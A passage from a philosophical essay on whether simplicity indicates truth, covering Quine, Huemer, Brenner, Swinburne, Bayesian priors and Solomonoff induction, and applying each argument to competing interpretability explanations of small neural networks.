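there is a set S of critics, with at least one member, such that whenever a member of S admires someone, that person is another member of S.

The variable S ranges over sets. Logicians have proved that no sentence of standard logic whose variables range only over people can express the same claim. Anyone who wants to keep the sentence must either accept sets or add something to their logic. The second option is another case of keeping the ontology smaller by enlarging the ideology.

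Parsimony still helped Quine decide which sets to accept. In his late book *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he favours an axiom that restricts sets to those that can be constructed in a certain orderly way, because it "inactivates the more gratuitous flights" of set theory. He also welcomes attempts to show that science can manage with much less. So he followed something like the anti-superfluity principle, by which we drop what explains nothing, but he judged what was superfluous by the needs of science as a whole.

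In 1948 Quine called sets and physical objects "myths", each from the standpoint of a more economical scheme. He did not conclude that they were unreal, as his essay "Posits and Reality" makes clear. The essay begins with molecules, which nobody had seen with the naked eye. The case for them was that they made physics simpler and more general and led to successful predictions. Quine argues that our case for tables has the same form, since we believe in tables because they organize our experience. He concludes that this is what evidence for the existence of things is like, and not a reason to call molecules only a useful fiction.

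### Four causes of apparent simplicity

In *On Simple Theories of a Complex World*, Quine (1963) asks why scientists regard the simpler of two theories as more probable, not just more convenient. He finds this puzzling because truth doesn't depend on which concepts we treat as basic, but simplicity seems to, as the example of "green" and "grue" showed. He then describes four causes that could make simple hypotheses seem to do well, or really do well, whether or not nature is simple.

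The first is wishful thinking, about which he says no more.

The second is that we perceive simple patterns and miss complicated ones. Quine's example is the white streaks, called streamers, that run down a printed page when the gaps between words line up. The streaks people notice are always straight or gently curved. If a typesetter makes one crooked, people stop noticing it, even though the gaps are still there.

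The third cause is the way scientists design their tests. Suppose an experimenter trains a dog to respond to various stimuli and uses the results to map which stimuli the dog finds similar. A critic objects that the training itself may have produced the pattern. The experimenter can answer by repeating the experiments in a different order on another dog. If the second map matches the first, that is evidence that the pattern existed before training and that the two dogs share it. If it doesn't match, the experimenter has learned nothing about what either dog was like beforehand, so the test can only provide evidence that dogs are alike.

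The fourth cause is that we keep score in a way that favors simpler hypotheses. If someone reports a measurement as 5.21 and a more precise instrument then gives 5.23, we say the first report was wrong. If the first report had been 5.2, we would say the new reading confirms it and adds a decimal place. Any reading between 5.15 and 5.25 agrees with 5.2, but only readings between 5.205 and 5.215 agree with 5.21, so 5.2 is ten times as likely to be confirmed if readings throughout that range are about equally likely. Quine thinks we treat equations similarly, in that we tend to call it a refinement when we have to add a parameter, but a refutation when we have to change the value of one we had already included.

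The first two causes are sources of error, since they could make simple hypotheses seem successful when they weren't. The other two do give simple hypotheses a better chance of confirmation, so Quine counts the third as a partial justification for preferring them. But none of the four requires nature to be simple. He concedes that scientists also prefer the simpler hypothesis when a complex rival is just as easy to test, and that the bias in experimental criteria can't explain this. He suspects that the third and fourth causes are more widespread than they appear, and ends by asking, without answering, whether they are widespread enough to explain the whole role of simplicity in science.

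In the scorekeeping argument, the report "5.2" is more likely to be confirmed because it claims less. If one person means exactly 5.200 and another means exactly 5.210, that advantage disappears. Quine's fourth cause therefore supports the agnostic razor, which stays neutral about SAME in the XOR network, but not the atheistic one.

Interpretability research has close parallels to Quine's third cause. Suppose researchers count a feature as real only if it appears in several dictionaries trained from different random starting points. They will take the features that recur as support for the view that there is one stable set of features, and they will attribute the rest to the training process. As with the dogs, the test can support the view but can't count against it. A training objective that penalizes every additional active feature has a similar bias, because it makes dense descriptions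 hard to find even if the network's own computation is dense.

### Equivalent theories

Underdetermination more directly threatens the idea that we can find the true theory. Quine thought that our total theory of the world might be underdetermined even by all possible observations. *Pursuit of Truth* calls two theories empirically equivalent when any observation would count equally for or against both. Its example, from Henri Poincaré, compares two theories of space. In the first, space is infinite and solid objects keep their size as they move. In the second, space is a finite sphere and objects shrink as they move away from its centre. Measuring rods shrink too, so no measurement can distinguish the theories. Only the second theory includes the notion of a "centre of space".

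The two XOR algorithms are not equivalent in this sense, because swapping the value of DIFFERENT can tell them apart.

Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, considers two complete theories that fit everything yet contradict each other. Bergström, in *Underdetermination of Physical Theory*, quotes Quine as saying we should insist that our own laws are true and that the other theory is false wherever it conflicts with them, because there is "no extra-theoretic truth". No one can stand outside all theories to compare the two with the world, so Quine rejects the natural view that one must be true and the other false although we could never find out which.

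Quine later described the problem differently, under the influence of Donald Davidson. If neutrinos have mass in one theory but not in another, and no observation could ever decide between the two, we can treat "neutrino" as two different words and spell it differently in the second theory. This removes the contradiction and leaves two compatible theories, one of which uses terms that can't be defined in the other.

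If the other theory is much clumsier than ours, *Pursuit of Truth* recommends excluding its special terms as meaningless, because they add nothing to what we can predict. Quine sees that this is a large step and comments that simplicity and naturalness are now "making the difference between truth and meaninglessness". On this proposal, simplicity helps determine which sentences can be true or false at all, rather than being evidence that the clumsy theory is false.

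The hardest case is a rival that is just as simple as our own theory. Quine distinguished two attitudes to such a rival: the sectarian calls only their own theory true and treats the rival's special terms as meaningless, while the ecumenist calls both theories true. In 1975 he took a view close to the sectarian one, and in an essay in his 1981 collection *Theories and Things* he restricted the word "true" to whichever theory we are using at the time. In 1984 he wrote that if we call one such theory true "we can call them all true" and regard them as different descriptions of the same world. By 1990 he admitted that he had vacillated, and suggested that the choice was only a question of words. A sectarian could still recognize that the evidence for both theories was equally good, and switch between them to get a different perspective on a problem.

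Bergström disagrees that it is only a question of words, since the two theories may posit different things and we have to decide which of them exist. He also thinks the ecumenical view is unstable. If A and B are both true, then "A and B" is true. But *Pursuit of Truth* rejects the combined theory as needlessly complicated, because it adds new terms and predicts nothing new. Bergström finds it unintelligible to accept each theory separately but refuse to accept both together. He seems right if "accept" means "believe to be true". Quine could refuse to work with the combined theory because it is cumbersome, but that isn't a reason to think it is false.

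Bergström also doubts that two theories would ever tie exactly. We have no precise scale for simplicity or for the other merits of a theory, so there is often no fact about whether two theories are equally good. Scientists dislike ties and will keep looking until they find a reason to prefer one theory. If this is usually how they settle on one theory, their agreement is weak evidence that it had no serious rival.

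### Truth and past success

Quine tells us to accept the simplest scheme and call it true, but he also offers explanations of our trust in simplicity that have nothing to do with truth. These positions are consistent if we distinguish what it means for a claim to be true from what justifies us in believing it, as he does in *Pursuit of Truth*. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, regardless of simplicity. Simplicity is one of the standards we use to decide whether to believe a claim.

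Quine thinks that if we have good reason to accept a theory, we have good reason to call it true, because he recognizes no higher standard of truth that the theory might still fail to meet. So he doesn't treat the simplest theory as merely convenient. But he also doesn't claim that anyone has confirmed independently of science that simplicity is a sign of truth, since he thinks no such check is possible.

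Quine's 1963 paper also doesn't argue that simplicity will keep working because it has worked before. It gives reasons to distrust that record, since biased tests and lenient scoring could have made simple hypotheses look successful. Bergström does note that Quine seems to regard simplicity and the other virtues of a hypothesis as means to successful prediction. Someone with Quine's outlook could also study scientifically how often simple hypotheses have survived. Huemer lists the paper among pragmatic theories of simplicity, which justify the preference by its usefulness. That is only partly accurate, because Quine also argues that the simpler hypothesis can have a better chance of confirmation.

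On the most defensible reading, Quine saw the preference for simplicity as part of what it means to form beliefs reasonably. He used it to decide what to call true, but he didn't claim to have shown that simpler theories are true more often.

Quine's refusal to step outside science matters less for trained networks than it might seem. A researcher can build a network that runs a known algorithm, give it to colleagues who don't know the algorithm, and see whether the simplest explanation they find is the right one. She needs to know something her colleagues don't, but she doesn't need a standpoint outside all theories. So whether simpler explanations of networks are true more often is an ordinary empirical question, and we can investigate it without rejecting Quine's view.

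### Whether economy about existence is evidence

Many philosophers have used parsimony to argue about what exists. Nominalists, for instance, deny that there are universals such as redness in addition to red things, and physicalists deny that minds involve anything beyond the physical. Huemer argues that these arguments seem credible because scientists use parsimony, but that its use in science doesn't justify them.

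He considers four accounts of why parsimony might be a guide to truth in science and finds that none extends to these two cases. One relies on science's record of success, and philosophy has no similar record. The others depend on how scientific hypotheses are related to their rivals and to the data. When the astronomer Urbain Leverrier proposed a new planet to explain the odd orbit of Uranus, he could have proposed two new planets, or three, or any larger number, each hypothesis more complicated than the last. But it is hard to say what "more of the same" would mean for someone who has proposed universals.

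The new planet also had to fit particular observations. By contrast, if nominalism can accommodate red things, it can presumably accommodate any other pattern of colours, and so can its rival. Nominalism then gets no credit for making a riskier prediction. If it can't accommodate red things, the data refute it and its simplicity is irrelevant. Huemer concludes that the taste for desert landscapes is probably based more on aesthetics than on evidence, though he allows that someone might find a better account or a better example.

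The philosopher of science Elliott Sober made a related objection in 1981. According to Huemer, Sober claimed that reducing one thing to another isn't a real use of Ockham's razor. Someone who holds that mental states are brain states still believes in mental states, so they haven't removed anything that their opponent accepts. Brenner says that Sober's later work accepts some philosophical uses of parsimony and rejects others.

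Brenner replies to the critics that it would be arbitrary to trust simplicity in science but not in metaphysics. The two subjects have no sharp boundary, and where people draw the line depends partly on which university departments take up which questions. Anyone who trusts simplicity in only one of them should be able to point to a relevant difference between the two.

Brenner thinks the differences that critics have proposed between science and metaphysics don't justify using parsimony in one but not the other. Uriah Kriegel objected that metaphysicians have no basis for assuming that the world contains relatively few things. Brenner answers that scientists have no better basis, so the objection counts equally against them. Willard argued that extending parsimony from science to metaphysics is circular, because it assumes that nature is uniform, and we believe that partly because it is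 the simpler view. Brenner replies that his argument doesn't assume uniformity, only that we shouldn't treat two claims differently without a relevant reason.

Brenner makes one argument for simplicity that nobody should dispute, which is that the claim "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone. This holds even for metaphysical claims, which many philosophers think are necessarily true or necessarily false. He compares them to the billionth digit of pi. That digit couldn't have been different, but someone who hasn't calculated it should still be more confident that it is even than that it is 3. However, the argument only supports leaving out the realist's claim that universals exist, and nominalists go further by denying it.

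Brenner also concedes that he knows of no good argument that simplicity indicates truth, even in science. He suspects that we may have to start from this assumption because so many of our other beliefs depend on it. This makes his position hard to refute but also limits what it can establish. If one of the accounts Huemer discusses explains why parsimony works in science, then Huemer has found the relevant difference Brenner asks for, because the conditions for that account aren't met in the metaphysical cases. If none of them does, parsimony has the same standing in science and metaphysics, but only because we can't explain why it should be trusted in either.

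### Whether a network has a feature for French

Interpretability researchers might well write, "This network has a feature for French." Taken at face value, the sentence means that there is an x such that x is a feature of this network and x is for French. The example isn't Quine's, but by his criterion anyone who accepts the sentence is committed to the existence of features, because the variable ranges over them.

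A paraphrase can remove this commitment. Let a(t) be the activations of a certain layer when the network reads a text t, which we can calculate from the text and the weights. Let d be a particular list of numbers, one for each neuron in the layer, and let c be a threshold. A researcher could then write:

For every text t in the test set, d · a(t) is greater than c if and only if t is in French.

Here d · a(t) is the sum of each activation multiplied by the corresponding number in d. If the original sentence was also meant to describe a cause, she could add that increasing the activations in proportion to d makes the network more likely to continue in French. Neither statement has a variable that ranges over features. Both require numbers, but Quine already accepted mathematical objects for other reasons.

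If the researcher can report everything she has found without referring to features, her findings don't oblige her to believe in features as something additional to weights and activations. One might object that if the paraphrase is equivalent to the original, it must implicitly carry the same commitment, but for Quine's purposes it is enough that the reference to features was avoidable.

Other sentences are harder to paraphrase. "This network has more features than neurons" and "some features in this layer correspond to no human concept" resemble the sentence about cross-fertile species, because they make general claims about features. A list of particular directions can't replace them, since they may be about features that nobody has found. The obvious solution is to define a feature as a direction in activation space that meets some condition C. The sentences then become claims about directions,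 which are mathematical objects. This definition identifies features with something we already believed in rather than eliminating them, as Sober said of reduction in general.

Everything now depends on C. If d separates French from other texts with some margin, so will infinitely many directions that differ very slightly from d. On Russell's analysis, "the feature for French" requires that exactly one thing fits the description, so the researcher needs a rule for when two directions count as the same feature. This matters for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which different dictionaries represented as many separate features or as a single block. Without such a rule, the question of how many features the network has is no more answerable than Quine's question of how many possible men are in the doorway.

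The paraphrase also replaces "feature for French", a three-word phrase people can reason with, with d, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody can reason with. The phrase is short only because it leaves out which direction is involved. Still, a researcher may have good reason to keep talking about features even if she doesn't think they are anything over and above the weights.

Suppose one researcher claims that features exist and another claims that there are only weights and activations, which behave exactly as the first researcher describes. They will predict the same result for every intervention. Huemer's doubts apply fully to this disagreement, and the second researcher's shorter list of what exists is no evidence that the second researcher is right. But changing the activations along the direction d could show that the network does not use d to process French, whether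 or not we count features among the things that exist.

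## Does simplicity make an explanation more probable?

Evidence can bear on whether the XOR network's output copies DIFFERENT or combines it with SAME, even though it may never settle whether features exist. A researcher who has seen only the network's four outputs can reasonably ask how probable each algorithm is, and whether the three-gate algorithm is more probable because it has fewer gates. Some philosophers treat it as a basic principle that simpler explanations are more probable, and others try to derive this from the mathematics of probability.

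### Swinburne's a priori principle

*Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes the thesis of a 1997 book by the philosopher Richard Swinburne: among theories that have equal scope, make our observations equally probable and fit equally well with background knowledge, "the simplest is most probably true". A theory's scope is how much it claims about the world, and how precisely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Swinburne considers the thesis a fundamental a priori principle, one we can know without evidence, and doesn't think anyone can establish it by observation or derive it from something more obvious.

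Swinburne (2012), in *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, explains why he gives simplicity so much weight. Together with his other writings, it suggests an argument with three premises:

- For any set of observations, infinitely many theories make them probable, and many of these theories disagree about the future.
- We correctly judge some of these theories to be more probable than others.
- Only simplicity can account for the difference, because scope matters little and a theory fits its background well when the two together are simple.

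He concludes that simplicity is evidence of truth, since without it we could infer nothing beyond what we have observed.

The premise about infinitely many theories is hard to deny. McGrew, in *Epistemic Justification*, a review of Swinburne's 2001 book of that name, discusses one of his examples. Someone measures y while x runs from 0 to 6 and finds that y is always 2x. The law y = 2x fits, but so does

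y = 2x + zP(x),

where z is any number and P(x) is the product of seven factors: x, x − 1, and so on up to x − 6. At every measured point one of these factors is zero, so the extra term vanishes. At x = 7 the short law gives 14 and the long one gives 14 + 5,040z. A measurement there would rule out most of these curves, but infinitely many others would pass through all eight points.

To show that we judge such theories correctly, *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (Swinburne, 2010) describes three old manuscript pages in similar handwriting that form one philosophical argument. One person may have written them all, or three philosophers with similar handwriting may each have thought of the same argument, with only page one of the first copy, page two of the second and page three of the third surviving. We prefer the single author, but we also know that such coincidences are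 rare, so it isn't clear that simplicity explains our preference.

His astronomical example is better. A rival to general relativity fits every observation so far, but under it, the stars will start following different equations tomorrow, when the galaxies reach a certain average distance apart. The rival involves no coincidence in the data, yet nearly everyone would still bet on general relativity.

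The premise that only simplicity could explain such judgments is weaker. In *Is Simplicity an Adequate Criterion of Theory Choice?*, Göhner, Kaiser and Suhm (2008) argue that Swinburne hasn't shown that fit with background theories reduces to simplicity. Scientists use accepted theories to decide which data matter and how to build reliable instruments, and none of Swinburne's measures of simplicity would help with either. Similarly, knowledge of how training works might favour one explanation of a network over another that is no more complicated.

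The main objection is that Swinburne restates what needs defending. He says we can see that our standards for judging theories are correct and that simplicity is one of them. McGrew points out that, on this view, philosophy can make the standards explicit but can't give them any firmer grounding. People do seem to share the preference for simplicity. In experiments that Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants diagnosed imaginary alien diseases, and their choices fitted a model that penalizes more elaborate explanations by a fixed amount, whatever the data. But this is evidence about how people judge explanations, and it doesn't explain why the penalty should lead to truth.

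Swinburne can reply that every justification ends somewhere, and that people who refuse to prefer any theory over its rivals can't predict anything in particular about the future. That is a good reason to have some preference among theories that fit the data, but a much weaker reason to prefer an explanation with three gates to one with five.

### Bayes' rule and the penalty on flexibility

Other defences of simplicity start from Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. For two explanations A and B and evidence E, the rule in its odds form is

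P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

The left side is the posterior odds, which compare the probabilities of the two explanations given the evidence. P(A) / P(B) is the prior odds, which compare their probabilities before considering the evidence. P(E | A) is the likelihood of A, which is the probability of the evidence if A is true. Simplicity could affect the posterior odds through the priors or the likelihoods.

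Simplicity often affects the likelihoods without anyone intending it to. Suppose an experiment has 100 possible outcomes. Hypothesis A predicts outcome 37 with certainty, while hypothesis B treats all 100 as equally likely. If outcome 37 occurs, A has a likelihood of 1 and B has a likelihood of 1/100, so even odds become 100 to 1 in favour of A. A gains this much because it ruled out every other outcome, any of which would have refuted it. *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis* concludes that the razor can sometimes be seen as a consequence of deeper principles.

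Huemer considers this the most promising account of why parsimony matters in science. A straight line, y = A + Bx, has two adjustable numbers, and a parabola, y = A + Bx + Cx², has three. Some parabola will pass as close as we like to any three points, but a line will do so only if the points nearly line up. If they do, they support the line. Adding entities has much the same effect as adding adjustable numbers. Leverrier's single new planet gave him a mass and an orbit to adjust. With 83 new planets, he would have had 166 such quantities and could have accommodated a far greater range of data.

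In interpretability, for example, someone who claims that a single named attention head produces a behaviour must predict that removing that head will destroy the behaviour, while someone who claims only that some group of up to ten heads produces it could accommodate many different results. If removing the named head does destroy the behaviour, that result supports the first claim more strongly than the second.

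Huemer notes that the argument gives simple models no advantage before the data are considered, and that it doesn't apply when a more parsimonious model is just as flexible as its rival. For the argument to apply, the simpler model also has to fit data that it could have failed to fit.

### When both explanations predict everything

The penalty on flexibility depends on the complex explanation leaving open something that the simple one predicts. The two XOR algorithms leave nothing open about the network's behaviour. Each gives the correct output on all four inputs with probability 1, so

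posterior odds = prior odds × (1 / 1) = prior odds.

Seeing all four outputs shouldn't change the researcher's odds, whether she starts at even odds or at 8 to 1 in favour of three gates. Running the network on the same inputs a million more times wouldn't change them either, since both algorithms predict every result. Swinburne states the general rule that when two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, one is more probable afterwards only if it was more probable before. Only evidence that is more probable under one algorithm than the other, such as the result of swapping DIFFERENT, can change the odds.

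This is the usual situation when researchers compare explanations that fit everything they have recorded. If both explanations predicted the data perfectly, the data support them equally. Any advantage the simpler one has must then come from the prior, though researchers may feel that it comes from the data.

Huemer discusses a similar problem with equations. The laws y = 7 − 2x and y = 7 − 2x + x² have no adjustable coefficients, so each has a likelihood close to 1 for any data it roughly fits. He replies that fixing a law's coefficients raises its likelihood but lowers its prior probability, and lowers it more when there are more coefficients to fix. Suppose each coefficient has ten equally likely values. A particular line then has 1/100 of the prior probability of lines in general, and a particular parabola has 1/1,000 of the prior probability of parabolas in general. If lines and parabolas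 in general start out equally probable, the particular line starts out ten times as probable as the particular parabola.

So Huemer's example still penalises flexibility, but now through the prior. This holds only if we keep treating lines in general and parabolas in general as equally probable, and that assumption needs its own defence.

### A prior that halves with every bit

One common proposal bases a hypothesis's prior probability on the length of its description. A hypothesis that takes L bits to state gets a prior proportional to 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the prior. One motivation is that L tosses of a fair coin produce any particular L-bit description with probability 2^(−L).

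Suppose the three-gate algorithm takes 40 bits to describe and the five-gate one takes 43. The prior odds are

2^(−40) / 2^(−43) = 2³ = 8,

or 8 to 1 in favour of three gates. If these are the only candidates, the three-gate algorithm has a probability of about 89%, and the outputs will never change that.

A colleague uses another description language, in which the three-gate algorithm takes 46 bits and the five-gate one takes 44. The odds are then 2² = 4 to 1 in favour of five gates, which gives the three-gate algorithm a probability of 20%. The two colleagues agree about every output and disagree about the probability only because they use different languages. If they gave the two languages equal weight and averaged the results, the three-gate algorithm would have a probability of about 54%.

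The exponential turns these disagreements about length into much larger disagreements about probability. In the earlier comparison of simplicity measures, the made-up explanations A and B were 72 and 40 bits long, which would make B more than four billion times as probable as A. With a ready-made list of standard rules, the lengths fell to 21 and 23 bits, which would make A four times as probable as B.

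A prior also has to be logically consistent. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a circle is a special case of an ellipse. The claim that planets move in circles therefore can't be more probable than the claim that they move in ellipses, even though a circle has fewer adjustable numbers. The usual reply, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to compare circles only with ellipses that aren't circles.

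In the XOR example, if the five-gate explanation allowed SAME to have any effect on the output, including none, it would include the three-gate explanation and so couldn't be less probable. The alternative to the three-gate explanation is therefore that SAME has some effect. But the strength of an effect can vary continuously, and if we spread our probability smoothly over all strengths, an effect of exactly zero gets no probability. To favour the strict three-gate algorithm, a researcher must reserve some probability for exactly zero. She might do so if the training method pushes unneeded weights to zero, but her reason would then be a fact about training. She could avoid this difficulty by claiming only that SAME's effect is negligible, but she would have to say what counts as negligible.

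### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff built the idea of favouring short descriptions into a general theory of prediction. His task is to predict the next bit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Imagine a universal machine (a general-purpose computer) that reads a stream of input bits as a program and prints output bits as it goes. We choose each input bit by tossing a fair coin. The probability Q(σ) of a sequence σ is the chance that the machine's output begins with σ:

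Q(σ) = sum of 2^(−|ρ|) over all minimal programs ρ for σ.

Here |ρ| is the length of ρ, and ρ is minimal if no shorter beginning of ρ makes the machine print σ. The method predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability Q(σ1) / Q(σ). Sequences with short programs tend to get high probabilities, so the method seems to favour simple patterns.

Some of its advocates think it may solve the problem of induction, which is the problem of justifying conclusions about what we haven't observed. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out the argument for the razor that he finds in many writings on the subject:

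1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable, in that their predictions generally converge on the truth.
3. Therefore, predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable.

Sterkenburg concludes that the argument fails. He shows that we can rewrite any of Solomonoff's predictors as a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of all "effective" hypotheses, meaning those whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. A Bayesian mixture is bound to be reliable if the true hypothesis is among the ones it averages. So the theorem shows that predictors built on the assumption that the data source is effective do well when that assumption is true, but it doesn't show that simplicity is the reason.

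The mathematics makes this clearer. Let hypothesis i have weight w(i), and let it give the observed sequence x the probability μᵢ(x). The mixture's own probability for x is a sum that includes w(i)μᵢ(x), so it must be at least that large. If we measure each predictor's total error by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, then

mixture's error − hypothesis i's error ≤ −log₂ w(i).

Sterkenburg (2026) gives this result in *Solomonoff Induction*, and it holds for sequences of any length. The mixture's total error exceeds the true hypothesis's by at most 3 bits if that hypothesis has a weight of 1/8, and by at most 10 bits if its weight is 1/1,024.

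The bound holds for any positive weights. We could give a 43-bit hypothesis eight times the weight of a 40-bit one, and the mixture would still converge if either were true. Weights that favour simple hypotheses improve the guarantee when the truth is simple and worsen it when the truth is complex, but they aren't evidence for either case.

The coin tosses don't matter much either. Sterkenburg's *Occam's data-compressor* gives a theorem that almost any other computable source of random input leads to the same class of predictors. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, for example, an input of ten 1s has a probability of about 35%, while the shorter input 000 has a probability of 0.1%. Short inputs no longer have a systematic advantage, but the class of predictors across all universal machines is the same as before. It is therefore hard to maintain that a preference for short inputs distinguishes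 these predictors.

Any attempt at a universal method also has limits. Sterkenburg presents Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer could generate this sequence, but the predictor will never learn it. Solomonoff's approach is meant to avoid this problem by allowing predictors that a computer can only approximate, but Sterkenburg argues that a more general version of Putnam's argument defeats this approach too.

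Even if Solomonoff's theory justified simple predictions, it wouldn't settle which of two mechanisms is right when both make the same predictions. After each bit, the mixture multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the bit, then rescales the weights. Two hypotheses that always make the same predictions therefore keep the same relative weights. The mixture can come to predict a network's outputs perfectly while its uncertainty about SAME stays unchanged.

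These criticisms don't automatically apply to the minimum description length principle behind MDL-SAEs. Sterkenburg notes that this principle applies to whole classes of models and doesn't depend on computability in the same way.

### Counting possible explanations

Huemer describes two accounts on which simpler theories deserve higher priors for more general reasons. His "boundary asymmetry" account begins from the fact that theories have a minimum complexity but no maximum. Let C₁ be the claim that the truth has complexity 1, C₂ the claim that it has complexity 2, and so on without end. Since exactly one of these claims is true,

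P(C₁) + P(C₂) + P(C₃) + … = 1.

An infinite list of probabilities can add up to 1 only if the probabilities approach zero. For example, the simplest explanation could have a probability of 1/2, the next simplest 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, which would always make the simpler of two explanations more probable.

But the probabilities have to fall only in the long run, not at every step. They could be 10%, 20%, 35%, 17.5%, 8.75%, halving from there, and they would still add up to 100%. On this prior, complexity 3 is the most probable. A contributor to the online discussion *Is simplicity truth indicative* is therefore wrong to claim that probability must fall steadily as complexity rises. Huemer suggests that a steady fall is more natural, because a peak at 3 would make us wonder what was special about 3. For a network, we might have an answer. If its training randomly disabled components,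 for instance, it may have learned to spread its computations over several of them.

The argument also applies only when there are infinitely many alternatives. A network with 20 attention heads has only about a million possible sets of heads. We could give each set the same probability without contradiction, so this argument gives no reason to favour the smaller ones.

Huemer's "numerousness" account still works with finite numbers. Suppose that simple and complex theories as groups are equally likely to contain the truth, but that there are more complex theories. Each complex theory then gets a smaller share of the probability. Applied to a network of 20 heads, with each circuit size from 1 to 20 having a probability of 5%, the account gives these figures:

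| Heads in the circuit | Possible circuits | Probability of each circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 5 | 15,504 | 1 in 310,080 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 1 in 3,695,120 |
| 18 | 190 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 in 20 |

A particular two-head circuit is about 82 times as probable as a particular five-head circuit. Even if we thought the true circuit was ten times as likely to have five heads as two, the particular two-head circuit would still be about eight times as probable. So, as Huemer points out, someone can prefer simple theories without believing that nature is simple.

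However, an 18-head circuit is as probable as a two-head one, and the full set of 20 heads is the most probable. The account favours explanations with few rivals of the same size, which aren't always the simple ones. Small circuits would regain their advantage if each explanation also specified what every head in the circuit does. With ten possible jobs per head, there would be 19,000 two-head explanations and 10²⁰ twenty-head ones. So whether the account favours simplicity depends on what we count as a separate explanation and on the assumption that every size is equally probable.

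### One cause or two

Sober has defended a more specific preference, which is to explain matching effects by a common cause. In Huemer's example, your computer and lamp go off at the same moment. The power may have failed, or the bulb may have burned out just as the computer crashed. A power failure would make them go off together, but two separate faults could have happened at different times.

We can express the general argument in a short calculation. Let c be the probability that a cause occurs, p the probability of each effect if it does, and q the probability of each effect if it doesn't. If both effects depend on one shared cause,

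P(both effects) = cp² + (1 − c)q².

If each effect has its own independent cause, with the same probabilities,

P(both effects) = (cp + (1 − c)q)².

The first expression exceeds the second by c(1 − c)(p − q)², which is positive whenever the cause is uncertain and makes a difference. With c = 0.01, p = 1 and q = 0, the shared cause makes the match 100 times as probable. The data here support the simpler hypothesis, so the argument doesn't need a prior preference for fewer causes.

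This argument assumes that the shared cause is about as common as each separate cause and influences each effect about as strongly. It also assumes that the separate causes occur independently, and that once we know whether the shared cause occurred, learning about one effect gives us no further information about the other.

Huemer changes his example to show what happens when the causes aren't equally common. You leave the lamp and computer on, go away for six months, and find both off when you return. Suppose the power is out for one hour in every thousand, while the bulb and the computer each have a 30% chance of failing at some point in the six months. The chance of arriving during a power failure is 0.001 and the chance that both devices have failed is 0.09, so two causes are now about 90 times as probable as one. Simplicity is irrelevant once we have these probabilities, and Huemer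 observes that nobody would want to give the power failure extra credit for being simpler.

Trained networks often violate the assumption of independence. Suppose two attention heads are both active on French text. A single earlier component might detect French and activate both, or each head might detect French for itself. Agreement between separate detectors would be a surprising coincidence if they were independent, but both heads process the same text and learned from the same training data, so we should expect them to agree even if they work separately. Their agreement is therefore little or no evidence for a single detector.

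### The case for and against a simplicity prior

In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) surveys the textbook explanations of how a bias toward simplicity could help us find complex truths, and calls them all "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, his charge of circularity applies even to the penalty on flexibility.

In the earlier experiment with 100 outcomes, hypothesis A predicts outcome 37, and we can divide the flexible hypothesis B into 100 versions that each predict a different outcome. If A and B both start with a probability of 1/2, each version of B starts with 1/200. When outcome 37 occurs, A is 100 times as probable as the one surviving version of B, but it was already 100 times as probable as that version before the experiment. A's advantage over that version therefore comes from a bias in the starting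 probabilities. If we had instead given all 101 specific hypotheses the same probability, the two survivors would be equally probable after the experiment.

Kelly seems right that this calculation can't justify the bias. But the alternative isn't neutral either, because if all 101 specific hypotheses start out equally probable, B as a whole has a probability of about 99% before anyone has run the experiment. We have to choose between giving A and B the same probability and giving A and each version of B the same probability, and probability theory doesn't determine that choice.

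The best case for a simplicity prior begins with this lack of a neutral prior. General relativity has countless rivals that fit today's data equally well but predict different future observations, because their departure from it could begin at any distance and take any form. If we gave each rival as much probability as general relativity, we could hardly learn anything from experience. A prior that favours simplicity lets us make predictions, and later data can correct it if it is wrong. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* makes a related, qualified argument that a preference for simplicity is a means to successful learning relative to a chosen class of models.

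This argument is much weaker for explanations that predict the same behaviour. The researcher can already predict all four outputs, so the prior doesn't help her predict them. And if she prefers three gates when the network uses five, running it on ordinary inputs will never reveal her mistake.

*Simplicity is not truth-indicative* argues that when the evidence supports two theories equally, the simpler one is generally no more likely to be true or close to the truth. It offers two other reasons why we prefer simple theories. First, people tend to elaborate a failing theory instead of rethinking it, so complexity can be a sign of past failures. Second, a fixed set of data can justify adjusting only so many parameters, and only to a limited precision.

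The point about elaboration applies to some complicated explanations of a network but not others. Suppose a team proposes a circuit of four attention heads, finds that it fails on some inputs, and keeps adding heads until it passes. We should be suspicious of the resulting circuit because the team repeatedly repaired it to fit the failures. If a computer had instead checked every circuit up to a certain size and returned the same set of heads, the circuit's size wouldn't be a sign of repeated repairs. A search through so many circuits might still find one that fits by luck, which we can check by testing it on new data.

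*Occam's Razor* (2016), a page of notes on the subject, goes further, claiming that experience contradicts any hope that simpler theories are more likely to be true. It gives no examples, so the claim is weak evidence by itself. The page endorses Kelly's view that the razor is a guide to inquiry, not a description of the world.

Probability theory gives good reasons to favour explanations that made risky predictions and, under the right assumptions, explanations with a common cause. Neither reason applies to explanations that predict all the recorded behaviour with certainty. A researcher who thinks the simpler of these is more probable is relying on her prior, and she needs some reason to think that networks trained in this way tend to contain simpler mechanisms. Without one, she can still test the three-gate algorithm first, but the four outputs don't justify believing that the network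 uses it.

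## Can simplicity be useful without indicating truth?

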